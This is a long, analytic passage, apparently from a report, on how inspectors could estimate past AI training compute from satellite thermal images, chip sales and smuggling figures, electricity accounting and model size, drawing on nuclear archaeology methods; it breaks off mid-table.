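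Only instruments that were working during a training run could have recorded it. HOTSAT-1 could have distinguished individual groups of cooling units, but it failed about six months after launch and left a small archive. Beyond Parallel mentioned commercial efforts of this kind but had to use Landsat. An analyst studying a run from 2024 would probably have to use Landsat too.

Ordinary photographs are much sharper. Commercial satellites can show details as small as 30 centimetres, enough to count the fans on a cooling unit. However, satellites usually take such images only when a customer orders them, so the archive has gaps. Trajectory Magazine's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications* notes that high-resolution images are scarce outside places that already attract attention. The European Sentinel-2 satellites cover almost all land every few days, and their images are free, but each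 pixel is at least ten metres wide.

### How heat leaves a data centre

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, a modern rack of AI chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack. Many operators remove the heat by pumping liquid past the chips. The liquid carries it only to the edge of the building, where outdoor equipment releases it into the air, and what a satellite can see depends on that equipment.

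Dry coolers and air-cooled chillers blow outside air over warm pipes or metal fins. The warm air rising from these units is almost invisible to a satellite. As Zhang and von Hippel explain, the gases in air emit infrared only at certain wavelengths, and the cooler air above absorbs most of it. A satellite's infrared camera mainly detects the warm metal of the units.

Evaporative cooling towers drip warm water through moving air. Most of the heat goes into evaporating the water. Warming a kilogram of air from 20°C to 30°C takes 10 kilojoules, and evaporating enough water to keep it saturated takes another 28. If the vapour condenses into droplets, the plume is visible to ordinary and thermal cameras. On a warm, dry day there may be no visible plume, even when every chip is running.

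Roof temperature is a less useful sign of activity at a data centre than it was at Portsmouth. The gas inside Portsmouth's machines was typically above 70°C, and roof vents let out the hot air around the machines. Data halls are much cooler, and insulated roofs hide most of the warmth inside.

Even at Portsmouth, the extra radiation from a roof ten degrees warmer than its surroundings would have carried away only about 2% of the plant's energy. The rest left in warm air and vapour. The plant used about 2,600 watts for each square metre of its process buildings, and a surface radiates about 6 more watts per square metre for each degree it warms. To work out the plant's total energy use from the roof's temperature, an analyst would have to know how that share changed with wind, sunshine and the design of the building.

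The same problem arises with cooling towers at data centres. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven towers that can together remove about 210 megawatts of heat. Each tower has two fans 5.5 metres across, so the 14 fan openings cover about 330 square metres, or 3% of a 100-metre pixel. If the air and droplets above them looked 15°C warmer than the ground, the whole pixel would look only about 0.5°C warmer, which is near the limit of what the older Landsat cameras could detect. A long plume or warm surfaces on the towers would make the signal stronger, and newer cameras are more sensitive.

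The roof's material could also cause a difference of half a degree. By Zhang and von Hippel's formula, two surfaces at the same temperature can appear a degree apart if one emits infrared 1.3% more efficiently. Comparing a site before and after construction doesn't isolate the servers' heat either, because replacing a field with roofs and asphalt changes the surface temperature even if every server is off.

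It is better to compare a finished site with itself in the same season of an earlier year. *Checks and Balances* (2016), published by 38 North, a website about North Korea, found concentrated heat at Yongbyon's reprocessing plant in spring 2016 that had not been there in spring 2015. This matched other evidence that the plant had been extracting plutonium. The analyst needs to know what the site was doing in the earlier period, and may have to rely on the owner for that information.

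### Estimating capacity from fans

Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out a way to estimate how much power a data centre could use by measuring its cooling equipment. Researchers identify the type of cooling from high-resolution images, then count the units and measure or count their fans. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gives the capacity of each unit. The formula is:

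IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power available for servers and networking. Cooling overhead accounts for the heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling equipment also has to remove.

The model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts for the Google building in Omaha, almost exactly the figure implied by the water flow stated in a permit. Epoch AI has found the true capacity of only two data centres, and the model's estimates were nearly perfect for both. Where Epoch AI had some other reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that value. These results are weaker evidence of accuracy than independent tests would be, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. More broadly, Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be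 within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so the estimate for a site that could supply 100 megawatts to its servers would usually be between about 70 and 140. The product specifications allow errors of up to a factor of two.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause much bigger errors. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled units at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model does not work on them, although each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

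Permits and company statements help to catch such mistakes. For the data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147. Fewer such documents may be available for a rival state's data centres. Outsiders also can't easily check how well other people would do with the same images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to interpret them. The research company SemiAnalysis has its own model but sells it privately. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis sometimes disagree. Epoch AI expected an Amazon site in Indiana to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

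The same power capacity can support very different amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site had 237 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s in September 2026. It projects 395 megawatts and the equivalent of 904,000 H100s by the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two-thirds while compute would more than quadruple, because newer chips do more with each watt. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside. When Epoch AI has no better information, it infers the type from the site's owner and the chips that company was buying about three months earlier.

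Cooling equipment also shows only a site's capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* judged two buildings at Abilene "likely fully operational" from an image taken in September 2025, but the chillers would have looked much the same whether the chips were running at full load or idle. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from drones to determine when a site has started running, but an inspector is unlikely to find archived drone footage of a rival's data centres.

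### What nine images show about average load

The reference run lasted 146 days. Landsat 8 and 9 would have passed over the site about 18 times, and if clouds spoiled half the images, nine would be left. In practice, the share lost can be slightly smaller. 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Facility* (2017) found 19 Landsat 7 images from ten months, of which seven were too cloudy. But the losses were uneven, and clouds left no usable images from November.

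Suppose all nine images show that the site was active. If the satellite passed at random moments and the site was active only 72% of the time, there would be a 5% chance of this happening. The analyst could therefore say with 95% confidence that the site was active for at least 72% of the run. If all 18 images were clear and showed activity, that minimum would rise to 85%.

However, Landsat crosses each place at about the same time of day, rather than at random moments. Both of the Portsmouth images whose times Zhang and von Hippel give were taken at about 9:45 in the morning. A data centre that was busy only during the day would look the same in such images as one that was busy around the clock. Images from ECOSTRESS could help, because it is on the space station, which passes over each place at different times of day.

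"Active" could also mean almost any level of power. Suppose an analyst estimates a site's maximum power at 140 megawatts, accurate to within a factor of 1.4, and assumes that the site used between half and all of its maximum when active. The true maximum could be anywhere from 100 to 196 megawatts. Over 146 days, the estimated electricity use would then range from about 130 to 690 GWh (the true figure is 490), which is far less precise than a monthly electricity bill.

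An analyst who could estimate power from each thermal image would do better. If each estimate had a random error of 30%, the average of nine would have an error of about 10%, plus any error in the model of the cooling system. Bernstein doubted that the shutdown of a single building at Portsmouth could be spotted, which suggests that even a 30% error would be hard to achieve with Landsat.

A short job can start and finish between two images. In eight days, the reference run's cluster could do about 2.7×10^25 FLOP at its usual rate. If clouds spoiled one image, the gap would be 16 days, enough for 5.5×10^25 FLOP. An owner who wanted the data centre to look idle could also reduce the load before each pass, since satellite orbits are public. Stopping for six hours every eight days would use up only about 3% of the cluster's time, though the pause might have to be longer because surfaces cool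 slowly. But few owners would have had a reason to do this before anyone proposed checking old images.

Repeated strong heat from a data centre's cooling units is good evidence that it was on, but a series of images without visible heat is only weak evidence that it was off. If each clear image of a running site had an even chance of showing strong heat, nine images would all miss it only once in 512 times. The true chance of missing it every time is higher because the misses could have a common cause, such as cooling equipment that hides the heat well.

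### Looking for undeclared sites

Outsiders have used satellite images to find large secret projects. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* describes how, in 2021, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists found more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China. Sensors and Systems, a trade publication, reports that two groups found about 230, and quotes one of the researchers as saying they could not have found one of the silo fields without frequent images of wide areas. The silos were easier to recognise than a data centre would be, because they formed a regular pattern in empty desert.

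Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby, although in China the substation is often indoors. Epoch's researchers have found some sites by eye. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and recognised the buildings because they resembled a data centre they knew in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. In both cases they already knew roughly where to look.

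Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity in early November 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%. This doesn't measure how many hidden sites a search would miss, because Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent data centres and covers the United States much more thoroughly than other countries. But most of the missing capacity presumably belongs to companies that weren't trying to hide it. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their six layers of verification, which seems right for this purpose.

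Dividing a training run between many small sites would make the search much harder. If twenty sites shared the reference run, each would give off roughly half the heat that a single fan on the Google towers in Omaha can remove, which is about 15 megawatts.

A large site could hide some of its heat in a river. Zhang and von Hippel calculated the flow needed to keep a reactor's waste heat from warming a river by 0.2°C or more, since ASTER can't detect less than that. By their figures, 140 megawatts would need about 170 cubic metres per second, and many large rivers carry more. The owner would have to mix the warm water in thoroughly, for example by releasing it through a long perforated pipe on the riverbed. The buildings, generators and power lines would still be visible unless the owner disguised or buried them.

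The archive is more useful once an analyst knows which site to examine, whether from an informant, a grid record or a shipment of chips. The analyst can then check years of free Sentinel-2 images to see when workers cleared the land and finished the roofs. Sharper images, if they exist, may show when the cooling equipment arrived. A cluster of AI chips can't run for long without cooling, so that date limits how early a large training run could have begun there.

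## Can counts of chips and surviving models limit how much compute was possible?

An inspector who doesn't know how heavily a rival's chips were used can still calculate an upper limit on their compute from the number of chips, how long they were installed and their published speed. A model that survives from the period gives a lower limit, because training it must have taken at least a certain amount of compute. The two limits can be very far apart.

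### The capacity ceiling

The upper limit is:

maximum FLOP = chips held × seconds installed × peak FLOP per second × highest plausible utilisation

Running 100,000 H100s at their peak 16-bit speed for a year would give 3.1×10^27 FLOP. How much of that peak to assume was used is a matter of judgement. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software, but that training runs commonly reach about 50%. Using 8-bit arithmetic doubles the ceiling, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's 8-bit peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second.

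| 100,000 H100s for one year | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation | 90% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 1.2×10^27 FLOP (2.5 reference runs) | 1.6×10^27 (3.1 runs) | 2.8×10^27 (5.6 runs) |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 2.5×10^27 FLOP (5 runs) | 3.1×10^27 (6.2 runs) | 5.6×10^27 (11 runs) |

The ceiling is most useful for ruling out runs that an owner had too few chips to complete. Even with 8-bit arithmetic and 90% utilisation, an owner with fewer than about 9,000 H100s could not have completed the reference run in a year. If the inspector assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, that threshold rises to about 32,000 chips.

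All of this depends on finding every chip. Missing a tenth of them makes the ceiling a tenth too low, and the inspector may rule out a run that happened. Overestimating the number of chips or their time in use is safer, because it only makes the ceiling less informative.

Multiplying the final chip count by the length of the period overstates the ceiling on compute if the stock grew during that period. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If a stock triples steadily over a year, its average is about 61% of its final size, so this method overstates the ceiling by about 65%. Chips also appear in sales figures before they are in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Finished servers can then take weeks or months to start running in a data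 centre.

### Counting chips from sales

Most public counts of AI chips are based on financial figures. Epoch AI estimates how much of Nvidia's quarterly AI hardware revenue came from each chip model, then uses estimated prices to calculate how many of each Nvidia sold. It estimates that Nvidia sold a combined 551,000 H100s and similar H200s in the first quarter of 2024, with a 90% range of 467,000 to 647,000.

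These estimates can be checked against Nvidia's statement that it shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, up to October 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for the H100 and H200 already add up to 3.6 million by the end of 2024. Two Hopper chips that Nvidia designed for China, the H800 and H20, add about 1.1 million, for a total of about 4.7 million. So either Nvidia left the Chinese versions out of its total or the estimates are somewhat too high.

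To add up different chip models, Epoch AI converts them into H100 equivalents (H100e) by comparing their peak rates in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total of AI chips above 15 million H100e. Bookkeeping mistakes can matter at this scale. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that stale data on a single company, Oracle, had inflated the total in one of its databases by around 1 million H100e, or about 5%. That error equals ten clusters the size of the one in the reference run.

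Production records might be better evidence than revenue. A foundry, the factory that makes the chips, processes silicon in round wafers, and a standard wafer has room for about 60 chips as large as the H100, not all of which work. If an inspector knew that a foundry had processed 1,000 wafers and that 60% to 80% of the chips worked, they could estimate its output at 36,000 to 48,000 chips. Foundries keep detailed records of both numbers but treat the share of working chips as a trade secret. Scher and Thiergart consider the supply chain for AI chips narrow enough to monitor, though monitoring would help mostly with future production.

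Customs records help show where chips went. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. Figures for China are particularly uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is generally opaque. The estimates in ChinaTalk's newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* are least certain for the A100, because Nvidia sold the same model all over the world. The chips Nvidia later sold legally to China were designed for that market, so they are easier to attribute.

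A figure in H100e also does not show how well the chips suit a large training run. Epoch AI warns that the conversion is approximate, though most accurate for training. ChinaTalk notes that the A800 and H800 do arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchange data with other chips more slowly, which matters a lot when thousands of them work on one model. The H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100.

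### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have brought many in anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had delivered chips with computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One half of this estimate tracks chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press reports allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, were diverted, and two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting hardware worth $2.5 billion, though the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million of it reached China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about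 86,000 at its sites. Like a gap in plutonium accounts, this inventory difference of about 50,000 chips doesn't show where the missing material went. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

Epoch AI then has to guess what share of smuggling has been discovered. Guided by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, it assumes between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%. Estimates of the total from the same evidence can therefore differ by a factor of eight.

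The other half of the estimate multiplies the number of dealers inside China by the number of chips each sells. The method comes from CNAS (2025), an American think tank, which found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

| Smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | Median, in H100e | 90% range |
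|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diverted shipments | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based its resale model on the one CNAS had built. Epoch AI also combined its two estimates by averaging random draws from each, which narrows the range. That is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, but both use several of the same cases, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider.

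Trade statistics provide more independent evidence, because two governments record the same shipment. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so importers presumably had less reason than exporters to misdescribe the goods. Such gaps can also have innocent causes, such as officials classifying the same product differently. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, used Southeast Asian trade data, corporate records and Chinese government records to trace three routes by which restricted chips probably reach Chinese users.

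Epoch AI estimates that China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100e legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips bring the total to about 1.9 million, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 million. In a year, 1.9 million H100s running in 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation could complete about 60 reference runs. The uncertainty about smuggling alone is equivalent to about 40 runs a year. A count of chips could therefore show that a small country or company had too few for a large run, but it can't rule out such a run by China or the United States.

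### Chips made at home or rented abroad

Outsiders know less about chips that a state makes itself, because no foreign seller reports the revenue. In Epoch AI's data, Huawei made 100,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in each of the first three quarters of 2024, along with 12,500 of the stronger 910C. Epoch AI warns readers not to take its ranges for Huawei too literally. The problem is growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reported in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI compute, at least by rated speed.

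The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a case in which Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate. It calculates that these chips would have had only about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's output that year. This is a good argument about which country leads, but 5% of Nvidia's output is still a lot of compute. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, 800,000 Ascend chips are equivalent to between 280,000 and 620,000 H100s, several times as many as the reference run used.

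Rented chips cause a different problem, because their owner and user are different companies and may be in different countries. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. Anthropic, for example, now uses Colossus 1, a data centre that is owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and, according to Epoch AI, reached 100,000 H100e in September 2024. It can also be hard to tell who used which chips within one company. Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* could only estimate that Google DeepMind had between about 1 and 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2025.

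Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally allow. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves these chips out, and an inspector who counted every chip in China would miss them too. However, rented compute may be easier to document than owned compute, because cloud companies usually bill by the chip-hour and keep records of what each customer bought. For a Chinese customer, those records may belong to a foreign company. The main weakness of these records is that a customer can rent through a front company.

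### Chips that have gone

An inspector who counts chips today misses those that the owner has scrapped or sold. These make little difference to a country's current total, because recent purchases make up most of it. If a stock triples every year, chips more than three years old are less than 4% of it. But an inspector investigating a run from three years ago needs to count those old chips.

It is hard to say how many chips should have disappeared for ordinary reasons. Large cloud companies typically spread the cost of a server over five or six years in their accounts, which reflects how long they expect it to be useful. The Titan supercomputer kept its GPUs for about seven years, and 22% of those in the failure study had at least one serious fault. Newer chips may fail more often. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted its training of Llama 3 about 220 times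 in 54 days, on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. If every fault had required a new chip, Meta would have replaced about 9% of the cluster's chips a year, though some probably needed only a restart.

If the owner of 100,000 H100s could account for only 78,000 and said the rest had broken down, Titan's record would make this believable. But the missing 22,000 chips could do 3.4×10^26 FLOP of 16-bit arithmetic in a year at 50% utilisation, two-thirds of the reference run. To check the explanation, an inspector could compare the manufacturer's list of serial numbers with the chips still present, then ask for warranty returns, sales contracts and recycling certificates for the others. Owners have had little reason to keep all of these records, and a chip may change hands several times before someone shreds it.

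### Subtracting the declared work

In compute accounting, the inspector subtracts the work an owner can prove from a site's total capacity and checks whether the remainder is enough for a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 H100s provides 876 million chip-hours a year. Suppose the owner proves that the reference run used 350 million and that answering users' requests used another 400 million. At 40% utilisation, the remaining 126 million chip-hours could supply about 1.8×10^26 FLOP, so the inspector could rule out a second run the size of the reference run but not one a third as large.

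Proving how much work was done is easier than proving how long it took. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to connect the two:

- **Assume that the work ran efficiently.** The inspector verifies the number of operations in the declared work, then divides it by the chip's peak rate and a high estimate of utilisation. This gives the chip-hours that the work should have needed.
- **Estimate all the operations that the chips executed.** Power readings and other measurements give a rough total, which the inspector compares with the operations in the declared work.
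- **Match physical patterns.** The inspector checks whether the power or data traffic recorded during each chip-hour looks like the declared work.

The first method can easily make an honest owner appear to be hiding something. The inspector has to assume a high utilisation, because otherwise an owner could run declared work more efficiently than expected and use the time saved for undeclared work. Suppose the inspector assumes 50% for the reference run, which actually achieved 40%. The declared operations then account for only 280 million of the 350 million chip-hours. The other 70 million look like undeclared work, and they are enough for 10^26 FLOP at the run's real utilisation.

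The second method has trouble with recomputation, in which training software repeats some calculations to save memory. If the software recalculates everything it can, the chips execute about a third more operations than the model needs. For the reference run, that would be 6.7×10^26 FLOP instead of 5×10^26. An inspector who ignored this would find 1.7×10^26 FLOP that appeared undeclared.

Honest owners can have other reasons for using chips inefficiently. They may accept lower utilisation to answer users faster, and they can use the same chips for scientific simulations or other work unrelated to AI. Baker and colleagues suggest helping owners reach the utilisation the inspector assumes, or agreeing in advance on a limit for recomputation, but neither is possible for a run that has already finished.

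A dishonest owner could hide compute use by exploiting an inspector's uncertainty about which chips did which job. In Baker and colleagues' simplified example, one server could do either 100 FLOP of job A or 200 FLOP of job B, while another could do 200 of A or 100 of B. The owner gives each server the job it does better, for 400 FLOP in total, but claims that each did the other job. The inspector then sees only 200 FLOP of declared work, which appears to have fully occupied both servers. The inspector can prevent this by refusing to accept such an inefficient division of work.

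### What works without earlier monitoring

Baker and colleagues suggest counting active chip-hours by installing electricity meters on each server's power supply, along with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Matching physical patterns also requires trustworthy recordings from the time. For a past period, an inspector could instead count the hours that the chips were installed, but would then have to treat idle time as possible undeclared work unless electricity records showed that the chips were idle.

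Inspectors can re-run parts of a past training run if the developer kept its files, but inference is harder to check because repeating it requires the requests that users sent. These can be confidential, and some AI companies let customers choose to have nothing stored. Baker and colleagues suggest that even under a future treaty, storing requests for a few days might be enough. The repeated output may also differ slightly from the original, because GPUs can add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. Developers can prevent this only if they set up their software for it beforehand.

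A data centre that spent most of a past year answering users therefore probably couldn't prove it by these methods. Its invoices and internet traffic records might support the claim, but they wouldn't show how much compute each answer had needed.

### Working backwards from a model's size

If a model survives, an analyst can estimate how much compute its training took. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters (the weights) to process every piece of text, the usual approximation is:

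C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the developer trained the model on. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Full recomputation repeats the first two, which raises the total by a third, from about six operations to about eight.

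Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta said it trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 4.05×10^11 × 1.56×10^13, or about 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Meta published the same figure, but this is a weak test of the formula because Meta presumably used much the same one.

Anyone who has a model's file can count its parameters, N, exactly. The file does not record the number of training tokens, D, and developers choose very different values. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 39 tokens per parameter and its smallest, with 8 billion parameters, on nearly 1,900. If an analyst found a dense model with a trillion parameters and knew only that D was between 20 and 200 trillion tokens, its training could have taken from 1.2×10^26 to 1.2×10^27 FLOP.

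The formula also needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. Putting the larger number into the formula would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 18.

Developers' documentation could supply the missing values, but it is often incomplete. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on its website. Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory whose documentation disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips, although the press has widely reported that DeepSeek used them too.

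If a model can describe an event in detail, its developer must have done some training after that event. This gives an earliest date for the end of training, which an inspector could compare with the declared history. It doesn't show how much of the training came after the event, because developers can add recent information to an old model with little compute.

### Why capability is a poor guide

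Analysts who can use a rival's model but don't have its file might try to estimate its training compute from how well it performs. Models trained with more compute generally perform better, but training keeps getting more efficient, and nobody knows precisely how fast. Published estimates of the annual improvement range from about 3 to about 60 times, depending largely on which models and tests the researchers compare.

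Suppose a rival's new model performs as well as one that took 5×10^26 FLOP to train two years earlier. The new model needed about 5.6×10^25 FLOP if efficiency has grown by a factor of 3 each year, but only 1.4×10^23 if it has grown by a factor of 60, a 400-fold difference. With a one-year gap, the difference would still be 20-fold, and the analyst may not know when the rival trained the model. The rival may also be more or less efficient than the rest of the field.

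Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the output of a stronger one, makes capability an even more misleading guide to compute use. It can take far less compute than reaching the same performance independently. If the stronger model belongs to someone else, the developer appears to have used more compute than it did. But a developer could also train a huge model in secret, distil it into a small one and show inspectors only the small one. The formula would then give the right figure for the small model but miss the compute used to train the huge one, which would be nearly all of the total.

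The formula leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model that wrote 100 trillion tokens during this stage would use 2×10^26 FLOP on the writing alone. Reinforcement learning doesn't change the size of the model file, and the developer may have discarded nearly all the attempts.

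Failed runs are even harder to detect. A developer may spend months on a run that produces a poor model, then fix the problem and start again. The final model is evidence only of the successful run. A state that wanted to hide a large run could delete the model before inspectors arrived, but it would lose the result of all that computing. It would more likely keep a copy on a few storage drives, which are much easier to hide than 100,000 chips.

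## How accurate would a combined estimate be, and what could it miss?

Estimates of past compute from chip wear, electricity records or satellite images can each be off by tens of per cent, and sometimes by a factor of two or more, so an inspector would want to combine them. Nuclear archaeologists combine evidence too. *An Integrated Approach to Nuclear Archaeology* (Göttsche, Figueroa and Frank, 2019) proposes using measurements together with operating records, because measurements alone cannot always reconstruct a production history with low uncertainty.

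### Updating a range of possible histories

Their research group combines evidence by Bayesian inference. The analyst starts with a range of operating histories that seem possible and gives each a probability, called the prior. A computer model predicts the traces that each history would have left. Once a laboratory has measured the real traces, the analyst raises the probability of the histories that predicted them well and lowers the rest:

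updated probability ∝ prior probability × probability of the measured traces if that history were true

Suppose inspectors think a reactor is equally likely to have used five or six loads of fuel. If the isotope ratios they measure are three times as likely after six loads as after five, the odds of six loads become three to one, so the probability rises from 50% to 75%.

The prior can include anything the inspector knows, such as a declaration, satellite images or the physical limits of the reactor. But a history given zero probability in the prior will stay at zero, however well it fits the evidence. If the true value lies just outside the starting range, the results may cluster at the edge, as Jung and colleagues found for Yongbyon, and the inspector would at least suspect a mistake. An inspector who left secret data centres out of the prior would get no such warning, because a hidden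 site leaves no trace in the chips or electricity bills of the declared ones.

### What reprocessing waste can reveal

In *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024), Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche tested the approach on 600 simulated waste samples, 200 from each of three reactor types: a graphite reactor modelled on Yongbyon's, a heavy-water reactor and a pressurised-water power reactor. For each sample, they tried to identify the reactor type and recover the fuel's burnup (the heat released per kilogram), the time since it left the reactor, the uranium's initial enrichment, and the power density (the heat produced per litre of core).

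The evidence was a set of isotope ratios from up to 18 elements, and each ratio had an assumed error of 10%. An algorithm chose the ratios that would best distinguish one history from another, and the researchers assumed a laboratory could measure them. That may be optimistic, because one of the ratios includes bismuth-211, which has a half-life of about two minutes.

The method misidentified the reactor type in one case and could not decide in another. In 573 of the 600 cases, it recovered all four quantities, meaning that each true value lay within the method's 95% probability range. This success rate is unremarkable, because a correctly calculated 95% range should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The test was also easy, because the samples came from the same simplified model of reactor physics that the researchers used to interpret them, apparently with no measurement noise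 added. It is more encouraging that the final ranges were usually much narrower than the starting ones, which means that the ratios contained real information.

Sometimes different histories left almost the same signature. In one graphite-reactor case, the method found two solutions, one with a lower power density and higher enrichment than the other. Further analysis of the same ratios would not distinguish them, but an inspector could do so by using the reactor's design or fuel records to establish how enriched the uranium was.

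Mixed waste was harder to analyse. The researchers simulated 190 mixtures of waste from two loads of power-reactor fuel and tried to recover the burnup and age of each load. They usually succeeded when at least one load had a high burnup, unless the other had a low burnup and made up very little of the mixture. When both loads had a low burnup, they mostly failed. This is a problem for arms control, because weapons programmes remove fuel early and so produce low-burnup waste. Even in the failed cases, the method gave a 99% probability that the burnup was below 15 megawatt-days per kilogram, from a starting range that went up to 50, so an inspector could have recognised low-burnup fuel without knowing exactly how the reactor had used it.

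For their 2025 study of Yongbyon, Jung and colleagues chose a new set of ratios that respond better at low burnup. With wide starting ranges, the method then found the right burnup for all five loads. Both studies treat the errors in different ratios as independent, though the 2024 paper acknowledges that the ratios are not strictly independent. If the nuclear data for one element are wrong, several of its ratios may be wrong together, and the method will give too narrow a range.

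Researchers have begun tests on real material. Figueroa and Goettsche, in *Nuclear Archaeology Based On Measurements Of Reprocessing Waste*, describe first trials with a database of measured spent fuel and with reprocessing waste from a laboratory in Karlsruhe. In an abstract in *Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2026), a conference programme of the German Physical Society (DPG), Jung reports correctly reconstructing the operation of a graphite reactor and a pressurised-water reactor from measured data. These are useful first checks of the physics, but two reactors are too few to show how often the method fails.

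Göttsche and his colleagues are also training neural networks to produce the updated probabilities directly. According to DPG's *An Overview of Physics and Disarmament Research in Germany* (2026), Unruh and Göttsche check whether the networks' ranges contain the true values as often as they should. According to the same programme, Rademacher analyses several isotope ratios together from a reactor's permanent parts to recover more of its operating history than total fluence. He has simulated this for Trawsfynydd and a heavy-water reactor.

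More careful analysis can also make an estimate look less certain. In DPG's *Nuclear Archeology* (2021), Jung and Göttsche report ranges of about ±10% for plutonium estimates from isotope ratios in simulated reactors, including Yongbyon's, and suggest that earlier work may have underestimated the uncertainty. The main source of uncertainty was the fuel's unknown burnup. For Yongbyon's estimated 77 kilograms, ±10% would be about ±8 kilograms, only slightly narrower than the ±9.9 kilograms that outsiders estimated without any samples, though the two ranges are not quite equivalent. The 2% error often given for graphite therefore seems realistic only when inspectors have good information about the fuel.

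### Combining three estimates of compute

The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical state that declares it has used the equivalent of ten reference runs, or 5×10^27 FLOP. An inspector makes three estimates of the true total. Errors in such estimates tend to multiply, so they are easiest to express as errors in the natural logarithm. A log error of 0.3 means the estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of e^0.3, or 1.35. The errors in the table are illustrative.

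| Evidence | Estimate, in reference runs | Log error | Typical factor | Weight |
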